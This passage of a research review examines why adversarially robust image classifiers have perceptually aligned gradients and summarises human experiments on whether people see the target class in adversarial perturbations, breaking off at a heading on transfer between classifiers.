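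$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every score. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities, the labels and the loss stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$, so with the right choice of $g$, the gradient map of every photograph would show a teapot.

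This trick doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, but a second one does. Adding a small, rapid ripple $a\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $a$, but changes each entry of its gradient by up to $am$. With $a = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient changes by up to 1 at every pixel. When a model is confident about an image, its loss gradient is close to zero, so even a weak ripple could hide it.

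### What robust training rules out

How much robust training limits this freedom depends on the method. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty on the gradient's length is strict. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, the ripple above would add about 392 to the squared length on average, far more than it could reduce the loss. Randomized smoothing averages the ripple away, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 moves each pixel across dozens of the ripple's peaks.

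Adversarial training, by contrast, barely penalises a ripple this low, because the ripple raises even the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. It does penalise a slope that keeps the same direction across the whole budget. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a slope of 1 per value would let an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raise the loss by about 96. The large-budget pictures of Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks have few ripples in practice, since PGD would otherwise get stuck on a nearby peak and never reach another class.

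Adversarial training doesn't restrict the shared function $g$ at all, because its loss doesn't depend on $g$. The same is true of training on noisy photographs. Kaur and colleagues made their pictures by raising the raw score of the target class, which $g$ could have changed completely. A low loss under noise or attack therefore isn't enough to explain why those pictures were recognisable.

### Classifiers as models of the image distribution

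Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier also acts as a rough model of which images are probable. If $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the probability of $x$ among images of class $i$, then the gradient of $f_i$ points in the direction that most increases this probability. Statisticians call this gradient the score, but "density gradient" avoids confusion with class scores. Their hypothesis is that a network's gradients look meaningful to the extent that they match the true density gradient, even though standard training doesn't reward this match.

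To test this, they trained four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. One had standard training. Another also had score matching, which brings the model's density gradient closer to the real one by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla_x f_i(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first term is the curvature of the class score, and lowering it makes each training image more like a peak of the density. The second term keeps the slope at that image small. Of the other two networks, one had the reverse treatment, which rewards upward curvature, and the other had only a penalty on the length of the gradient. The researchers ran gradient ascent on each network's class scores from random inputs and had a separate classifier label the resulting images.

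| Training | Accuracy on test photographs (%) | Generated images that the separate classifier labelled as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |

None of the images looked realistic, but score matching and the length penalty made them smoother and produced gradient maps that followed the objects better. Surprisingly, the length penalty did best, although it doesn't use the distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret couldn't explain this. They conjectured that score matching and adversarial training have similar effects, and left the proof to future work. The separate classifier is also a weak test, since it accepted more than half of the standard network's noisy images.

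### Off-manifold robustness

A later paper, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, offers a reason why robust training might have this effect. It starts from the data manifold of natural images. From any photograph, a few directions lead to other natural images, for example by turning the object slightly. These directions form the tangent space at that photograph. All directions at right angles to it lead off the manifold, so any perturbation $u$ splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$. A model is off-manifold robust if random noise changes its output mostly through the on-manifold part, so that this ratio is small:

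$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

The gradient splits in the same way. If its on-manifold part has length 3 and its off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold share of its squared length is 16/25, or 64%. Their first theorem shows that this share equals the ratio above for very small noise. Small noise changes the output by $\nabla f \cdot u$, whose average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the same holds for the off-manifold part alone. The theorem therefore describes one property in two ways, but doesn't show why a robust model should have it.

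A gradient has no particular tendency to lie on the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju estimated the tangent space of CIFAR-10 with 128 dimensions out of 3,072, and a random direction has only about 4% of its squared length in such a space. Robust training doesn't obviously help, since its penalties treat all directions alike. But the penalty is only half of the training objective. For a penalty on gradient length, the objective is

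$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

All the training images lie on the manifold, so the loss $L$ depends on how the output varies along it. Shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient makes the classes harder to separate, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not, so training should remove the off-manifold part first.

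This argument is exact for a linear model. If every training image has a black border, the weights on the border pixels never affect the loss, and a penalty on their size sets them to zero. For deep networks the argument is informal. It assumes the two parts of the gradient can change independently, and the researchers say they have no rigorous version.

### The best possible classifier

Lying on the manifold isn't enough to make a perturbation look like its target, because turning a dog's head also stays on the manifold. A second argument covers the choice of direction. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one that someone would build who knew exactly how probable every image is in every class. When the classes are equally common, its gradient towards a class $t$ is

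$$\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

If this classifier assigns a photograph a 99% probability of being a dog and a 1% probability of being a cat, the gradient towards "cat" is 0.99 times the difference between the direction that makes the picture more probable as a cat and the direction that makes it more probable as a dog. When cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the background cancels and only the animal changes. The gradient depends on the photograph, unlike the single fixed pattern of the Gaussian model.

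Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which is the rest. They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful if and only if they lie on the manifold of signals. They tested one consequence on images that showed an MNIST digit with a letter "A" above or below it. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger in a robust network. They note that in a dataset with many varied classes the background may predict the label too, in which case the whole image is signal. That could well be true of ImageNet.

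A weak point of the argument is its assumption that directions off the manifold carry no information about the label. In the Gaussian model, the gradient of the best classifier for clean data lay almost entirely along the direction in which images varied least. The shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs also contain faint patterns that carry information about the label. A Bayes-optimal classifier would use these patterns too, so its gradient might look like noise. The argument therefore explains visible features only if the faint patterns are unimportant or the distribution is first blurred enough to destroy them. The paper does in effect blur the distribution, because the probabilities are undefined off the manifold and the researchers extend them by using the distribution of slightly noisy images.

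### Three regimes

Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. To measure sensitivity, they added noise of a fixed size along the estimated tangent space or at right angles to it, and recorded how much the output changed.

They then compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which provides an independent estimate of the density gradient. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's cleaned-up version of an image $x$ with noise level $\sigma$, the estimate is

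$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2},$$

an arrow from the noisy image towards the clean one. They displayed both gradients as pictures and rated their similarity with LPIPS, a measure that compares the activity the two pictures cause in AlexNet and tends to agree with human judgements of photographs. As they strengthened the robust training, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Match with the diffusion model |
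|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Starts above on-manifold, then falls | Roughly constant | High | Poor, improving |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Best |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Declining |

All three training methods produced this sequence. The decline at the end follows from the argument about the penalty. Once the off-manifold part of the gradient is nearly gone, the penalty can only shrink the on-manifold part, which the network needs for the task. Too much robustness should therefore reduce both accuracy and alignment, and it did. On ImageNet, alignment improved with robustness over the whole range of ready-made models. On a version with 64 × 64 images, for which the researchers also trained excessively robust models, it eventually declined. Aggarwal and colleagues had seen something similar when their weakest adversarial training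 gave the best boxes around birds. Nobody can yet calculate in advance where the decline begins.

In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the diffusion model had no class information, so Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju added up the gradients of all ten class scores, taken before the softmax. Adding the same function $g$ to every score changes this sum by $10\nabla g$ but leaves every probability unchanged, so the sum is exactly the part of the gradients that has no influence on the classifier's answers. Single-class gradients gave the same pattern when compared with a class-conditional diffusion model. The result for the sum suggests that robust training shapes even a part of the gradient that doesn't affect the loss. This fits the idea of a hidden density model better than the idea that training just removes whatever an attacker could use.

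LPIPS is also limited here because researchers validated it on ordinary pictures, not on gradients displayed as images. The match with the diffusion model is better evidence than judging by eye, but it doesn't directly measure whether people recognise anything in the gradients.

### Training for aligned gradients

If aligned gradients are only a side effect of robustness, producing them by other means should do little for robustness. Ganz and colleagues tried this with an objective that contains no attacks:

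$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, v_t(x)\big)\Big).$$

The second term is zero when the gradient of every class score points along a chosen direction $v_t(x)$. It does not depend on the gradient's length, which matters because penalizing that length is already known to make networks robust.

Nobody knows the true directions, so the paper uses four substitutes. Three point from the image $x$ towards a representative of class $t$: an arbitrary training image, the class average, or the image closest to $x$ in a limited set from the class. The fourth is the density gradient for class $t$ minus the density gradient for images in general, both taken from a diffusion model. It was computed at a medium noise level, because low noise gave meaningless directions and high noise gave directions unrelated to the image.

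After training, large targeted perturbations added visible features of the target class. The researchers then measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
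| Aligned with the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned with the nearest image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Alignment with the diffusion model also helped on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack from 0% to 29.3%, close to the 30.5% from adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised accuracy from 2.4% to 25.2%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs, accuracy under an ℓ2 attack was 66.0% with alignment and 46.0% with adversarial training. Adversarial training was a weak baseline on STL, however, because it needs a lot of data, and its network classified just 55.0% of clean STL images correctly.

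A defence that reshapes the gradient might only mislead attacks that follow it, as some earlier defences did. However, the method was tested with AutoAttack, which is much harder to withstand than plain PGD, and the results were consistent with real robustness. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 30.4% when the ℓ2 budget doubled to 1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 reduced it to 1.9%, so the attacks found more errors when allowed larger perturbations. The network also did well against blurring and salt-and-pepper noise, which don't depend on its gradients. But Ganz and colleagues report no attack designed for their own method, and measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The evidence is good enough to show a real gain over standard training, but weaker for the claim that the method matches adversarial training.

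It's also unclear whether the gain comes from meaningful gradients. The direction from a photograph of a cat to one arbitrary photograph of a horse is a poor guide to making that cat look like a horse, yet aligning gradients with such directions gave 46.6% under the ℓ2 attack. A simpler explanation is that the classifier works like the radial basis function networks in which Goodfellow had seen the target class years earlier. If the gradient of a class score pointed towards the same reference image from everywhere, the score would depend only on the distance to that image, which small perturbations barely change. Aligning the gradients with smooth but meaningless reference images would have been a useful control.

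The diffusion model's directions added about 8 more points on this network and far more on a vision transformer, a design that divides the image into patches. On the transformer, the three simple directions gave only 14% to 15% under the ℓ2 attack, while the diffusion model's gave 61.0%. So better directions seem to help, although they also bring in information from a generative model that the other networks never had.

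### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, also assume the data has a particular structure, but they use it to explain how training shapes a network's weights. In their model, each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. Training gives each unit of the network weights that mostly match dictionary patterns useful for the task. But every training step also adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average, and these additions build up into a faint "dense mixture" of many dictionary patterns in each unit.

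Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and ±0.005 on each of 10,000 others. A clean image of length 1 that contains 50 patterns of equal strength typically activates the mixture of small weights by about 0.005. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture activates it by 0.05, ten times as much, because it adds a little of all 10,000 patterns at once. The mixture therefore does almost no harm on clean images, but an attacker can easily exploit it with a small perturbation.

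For two-layer networks on such data, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training leaves these mixtures in place however much data it uses, and that adversarial training removes them. Adversarial training mostly keeps the features that standard training found and cleans a small part of each. Consistent with this, they found that in AlexNet and ResNet-34 the weights of most units before and after adversarial training were highly correlated. The proof covers dictionary patterns at right angles to one another, so the mixtures can arise without superposition. They come from the data and the training method rather than the random starting weights, so in this model perturbations also transfer between separately trained networks.

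The theory is about robustness and only indirectly explains how perturbations look. Once the mixtures are gone, an attacker has to add individual dictionary patterns. These will be visible if they correspond to things like edges and fur, but the proof doesn't require them to.

### How many images a model assigns to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, turned from the neighbourhood of photographs to the whole space of possible images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as every input that it assigns to the class with high confidence:

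$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample from it, they start with an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of $c$, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the collected samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions. Samples that vary equally in ten directions have a ratio of 10. If one of the ten variances is 91 and the rest are 1, the ratio drops to 1.2. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In 2 dimensions the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first, and in 20 dimensions only 3.5%. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an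 enormous number of samples.

The participation ratio is about 10 for real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network's perceptual manifold. The ratio was also high for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, when tested at its full resolution of 150,528 pixel values. It was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and just as high for a string of random letters.

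Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and was about 250 for the most robust network. The pictures showed the same trend, but more weakly. The next table covers four of these networks, with robust accuracy measured at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
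| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse, dog |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog, horse |

For the last two networks, the table lists only the classes with recognisable samples. The samples from most of their other classes still looked like noise. On ImageNet, the samples from the most robust networks showed textures and parts of objects.

The result for the network with 43.2% robust accuracy is surprising because Aggarwal and colleagues got pictures of other classes from a much less robust model. The two searches differ in when they stop. An attack with a large fixed budget keeps changing the image after the network is confident, so it shows where the gradient leads. Salvatore and colleagues stop at 90% confidence, so their images show how little structure is enough for the network to reach that confidence. Following a moderately robust network's gradient can eventually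 produce a visible dog, even if the network is confident long before a person would see one.

The reported "dimension" is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so any image with a probability above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood of images that also exceed 0.9. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions. The samples spread less evenly in robust networks, and how evenly they spread depends on how far the search has to travel. A million samples of untouched random noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the standard network's 3,060 mostly reflects how little its search moved. That is an important fact about the network, but the reported link between low dimension and long distance is partly built into the method.

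The confidence threshold may also account for some of the visible structure in the robust networks' samples, because it is stricter for them than for standard networks. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore includes most photographs of a class for a standard network and excludes most of them for a robust one.

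Salvatore and colleagues believe that high dimension makes networks vulnerable. They argue that a set with more dimensions fills more of the space, so every image lies closer to it. In a toy model with flat, randomly placed sets in a space of $D$ dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to a set of dimension $d$ is at least $(D-d)/6$. With $D = 3{,}072$, this lower bound is 510 for $d = 10$, 470 for $d = 250$ and 2 for $d = 3{,}060$. In real networks, the distances they measured from random noise also grew as the dimension fell, as did the distances from photographs in a check on one class.

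Yet an attack at 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, and it still defeats the best of these networks on more than a quarter of test images. It only has to push a photograph across the nearest boundary, which may be far easier than reaching a confident example of another class. The dimension may explain why standard networks are so fragile, but it explains much less about the errors that remain in robust ones.

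### Causes and correlations

Of these accounts, only the off-manifold one gives both a direction for the perturbation and a reason why robust training would favour that direction. Feature purification explains how the vulnerable part of a network arises during training. The work on perceptual manifolds describes how much visible structure an image must have before a network classifies it with confidence, but does not explain why robust training increases that amount.

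They also offer different kinds of evidence. When Srinivas and Fleuret made a network better or worse at modelling the density of images, its gradients improved or worsened too. This is evidence that density modelling affects gradient quality, although their method also changed the length and curvature of the gradients. Ganz and colleagues made networks robust by changing the direction of their gradients, which shows that gradients can affect robustness but not that adversarial training works that way. Allen-Zhu and Li proved cause and effect, but only for small networks and artificial data. The 18 networks studied by Salvatore and colleagues differ in design, training data and training method as well as dimension, so the trend across them is a correlation. Only the toy model links dimension to vulnerability directly.

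Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju varied the strength of robust training and saw off-manifold sensitivity and alignment change together, which shows that robust training affects both. To test whether losing off-manifold sensitivity makes gradients recognisable, one could penalise only the off-manifold part of the gradient. If it does, the perturbations should show the target class with little loss of accuracy. If they still look like noise, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found probably lie on the manifold too, and robust training must be removing them for some other reason.

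## Whether people see the target: experiments since 2018

Whether a perturbation looks like its target depends on the viewer, but most of the findings so far rest on the researchers' own judgment, with the exception of Ross and Doshi-Velez's pilot study of 11 people. When people are shown a photograph with a small perturbation and asked what it is, they nearly always name the original object, because it is still clearly visible. Most experimenters have therefore made that answer harder or impossible to give, for example by showing the picture very briefly or leaving the correct answer off the list of choices. This makes a faint effect easier to detect, but it also makes the task less like ordinary vision.

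### A fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise. Participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each perturbation had to fool ten standard ImageNet networks at once. The researchers added a layer in front of each network to blur the image the way the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 out of 255. Perturbations of that size are easy to notice, but the researchers judged that someone with unlimited time would still name the original class.

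The control was the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping it keeps its strength and texture but breaks its match with the photograph. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse on it than on the control.

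More mistakes could just mean that the perturbation hid details people needed to recognise the object. A second test avoided this problem by offering only two answers, both wrong. For example, participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40 and had to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the target significantly more often than the chance rate of 50%. The bias was clear in their fast answers but not in their slow ones.

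Elsayed and colleagues also made versions of one cat photograph that they did not use in the experiment. They thought the cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks or removed the blurring layer. Jalwana and colleagues later got recognisable patterns from a standard network by optimising over many images, and optimising over many networks may have a similar effect.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) begins with what looks like the same experiment. It has the same 38 participants, the same number for each pair of classes and the same budget, and all seven of the earlier researchers took part, so it probably isn't an independent replication. But it does give the size of the effect, with upright perturbations raising the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. When 50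 other people classified cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may therefore come from covering up important parts of the animal.

### Two steps out of 255

Their next three experiments are more informative because they used budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255 and set no time limit. In each experiment, about 390 online participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

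In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or less damaged one. Averaged over the four perturbation budgets, they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about roughly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The result was similar when the second version had a mirror image of the first version's perturbation. The effect was 3 to 5 points when the photograph already showed the class in question and one version was perturbed to look more like that class and the other less.

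At the smallest budget, people chose the predicted omelette 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object in a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at a budget of 16.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, with those from a self-attention network, which relates distant patches to one another. People more often chose the self-attention network's version as closer to the target. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preference for a picture was weakly correlated with how much edge structure its perturbation had (0.16). A slightly altered contour may be enough to sway a forced choice, even if nobody sees the target in the picture.

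### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had reported much stronger agreement. They told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. They ran eight experiments online, seven with 200 participants each and one with 400, and let participants answer at their own pace.

Most of the pictures were not perturbed photographs. Many were "fooling images", abstract patterns evolved until a network confidently gave them a label, so they had no budget at all. Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with an altered surface. The table gives average agreement with the machine for seven of the experiments, as recalculated by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images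 tell us about human vision?*

| Pictures | Choice | Agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterns like television static | 8 pictures for one label | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
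| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6 | 50 |

Zhou and Firestone had instead mostly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was 88% in the test with 48 labels. But that share included anyone who chose the machine's label for at least two of the 48 pictures, and half of those who chose it for only one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as better than chance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants chose the machine's label for even half of the pictures.

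Their main objection was to the answer options. One evolved pattern, which the network labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. If the other option is a random label such as "baseball", the colour alone suggests the volcano. Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the patterns to 100 people, each with four labels that all shared some obvious feature with the picture, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another 100 people, who got random alternatives, agreed 49.8% of the time. The network was over 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

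These results also bear on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture, which holds that people will tend to judge that an adversarial pattern resembles its target if the pattern is visible and works on many accurate models. Dujmović and colleagues tried 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People again did better than chance with random alternatives, but slightly worse than chance with closely matched ones. So many networks can give a pattern the same label when people see only a colour or texture that would fit several objects equally well. However, the patterns were not perturbations of photographs, and none of the ten networks was known for robustness.

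Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could decipher a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph, like the one that changed a model's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Their experiments show that people can often make sense of a visible pattern once they have a label for it, which is much weaker than showing that people recognise the target unprompted.

### Perturbations from robust networks

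Unlike the experiments above, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared robust networks with a standard one. The researchers used a standard ResNet-50 and three more that they had adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They chose photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. For each photograph, they used PGD to make one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for every other class.

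The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and people then chose among the nine class names with no time limit. The researchers used trials showing a plain circle or triangle to measure how often each person clicked carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

They concentrated on perturbation budgets up to 30, because random perturbations of that length don't stop people from recognising an object. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, changes each pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

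| Source of the perturbation, budget 30 | People no longer named the original class | People named the target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network trained at 3 | About 90% | About 60% |
| Standard network | Rarely | No targeted effect |

People guessing at random among the nine names would pick the target 11% of the time. The list also included the original class, the correct answer, which people would normally pick without hesitation. This makes the 60% much more impressive than Zhou and Firestone's 74%, which came from a choice between two options, one of them random. The effect also didn't depend on a hurried glance, since the untargeted perturbations worked about as well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

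The size of the perturbations can't explain the result, since those from the standard network had the same budget. Adding pixels from the target class isn't enough either. When Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class and scaled the change down to the same size, people's answers stayed at the baseline. Evidently, most of the difference between two photographs has little effect on people's answers, and a robust network's gradient gives the few changes that affect them most.

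The targeted effect also occurred with other starting images. It was 51% for pictures of the same nine classes from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for random noise. Noise contains no object to compete with the target, but the results for some classes were unconvincing. The researchers also targeted nine new kinds of animal by moving each photograph's representation towards the average for 60 example pictures. People again tended to name the target, but less often than before.

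Training for more robustness did not always strengthen the effect on people. Perturbations from the network trained at 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, but those from the network trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less at any given budget. Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations also produced a significantly weaker targeted effect.

The researchers also estimated the budget at which people start to name the target more than 10% of the time. It was about 9 for the network trained at 3 and 11 for the one trained at 10. These estimates are rough, since the same procedure gives 196 for the network trained at 1, far beyond any budget they tried.

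The perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second robust network. So even a robust network changes its answer in response to perturbations too small for most people to notice. Gaziv and colleagues tested only one architecture.

### Metamers

A perturbation shows which changes a network responds to, while *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) examines the changes it ignores. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network, although the two may look completely different. The researchers made metamers with much the same search as Engstrom and colleagues, always starting from random noise, and repeated it for several stages of each network.

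In each experiment, about 20 people saw natural images and metamers, each followed by a noise mask, and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard networks, people easily recognised metamers from the early stages but were close to chance on those from the last stages. Many of these looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. Training the networks without labels didn't help, and neither did training them to rely less on texture.

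Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognisable than those from standard networks, though those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Feather and colleagues also tried favouring smooth images when making metamers from a standard network. This improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did, so smoothness cannot be the whole explanation.

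Whether a network had adversarial training mattered more for recognisability than how robust it was. Across 26 visual models, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, and people recognised one version's metamers much more often than the other's. These results fit Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that a little adversarial training is enough to produce visible features.

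People could also usually recognize a model's metamers if other networks could classify them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This would be expected if the features that networks share were also the ones people can see, but the metamers were built from noise, with no limit on the size of the changes. A small perturbation of a photograph could still contain a signal that many networks respond to and people miss, as it did with the omelettes.

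### When the original label no longer fits

As with the large-budget images of 2018, a network that stops labeling an image "dog" has arguably made no mistake if 90% of people no longer see a dog in it. Elsayed and colleagues had counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label that people gave the clean image, because they assumed their perturbations were too small to change the true class. They also noted that a perturbed image is no longer a photograph of any real object, so its true class is hard to define. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they see, and a large enough perturbation changes their answers.

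In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks can change what people see even at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained a robust network on 300 million synthetic images, and it classified 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. In a small study, they then asked people to label the attacked images that had fooled the network. They estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, because roughly 10% no longer fit their original label. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people.

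Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many smaller networks and extrapolated from the results. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power, which is close to their estimate for people. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so people may misread some of them without any attack, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute people's 10% error rate to the perturbations.

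People no longer see the original class in these images, but a benchmark that keeps the original labels counts it as an error when a network doesn't either. If all of these images are among the 26% of the test set that the network got wrong, they make up nearly two-fifths of its errors. The other errors, about 16% of the test set, would then be images in which people still saw the original class. An image that no longer looks like a horse also doesn't necessarily look like the class the network chose.

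### What people see at ordinary budgets

On larger photographs, perturbations at ordinary budgets hardly change what people report. An ℓ2 budget of 3, common for training ImageNet models, amounts to about two steps per pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people name the target less than 10% of the time at that size, even when the perturbation comes from a robust network. At a similar size, Veerabadran and colleagues found a real effect, but the preference was only 52%, and detecting it took hundreds of people and a forced choice.

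The strong evidence that people see the target therefore comes from perturbations several times larger than those the robust networks were trained to resist. At those sizes, the difference between robust and standard networks is large, and the evidence for it no longer depends on researchers' judgement. Engstrom and colleagues had reported that some features of the target appear even in small perturbations made against a robust network. None of these experiments tested that directly, which would mean asking people whether they could find parts of the target in a picture while still naming the original object.

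## Whether visible features explain transfer between image classifiers, 2019 to 2026

A perturbation can transfer between networks even when people hardly see the target in it. The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested barely swayed people's choices, but usually swayed the output of a network that wasn't used to make them. Visible features could still help perturbations transfer, and could be the main reason that those made on robust networks do.

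### Two accounts of transfer

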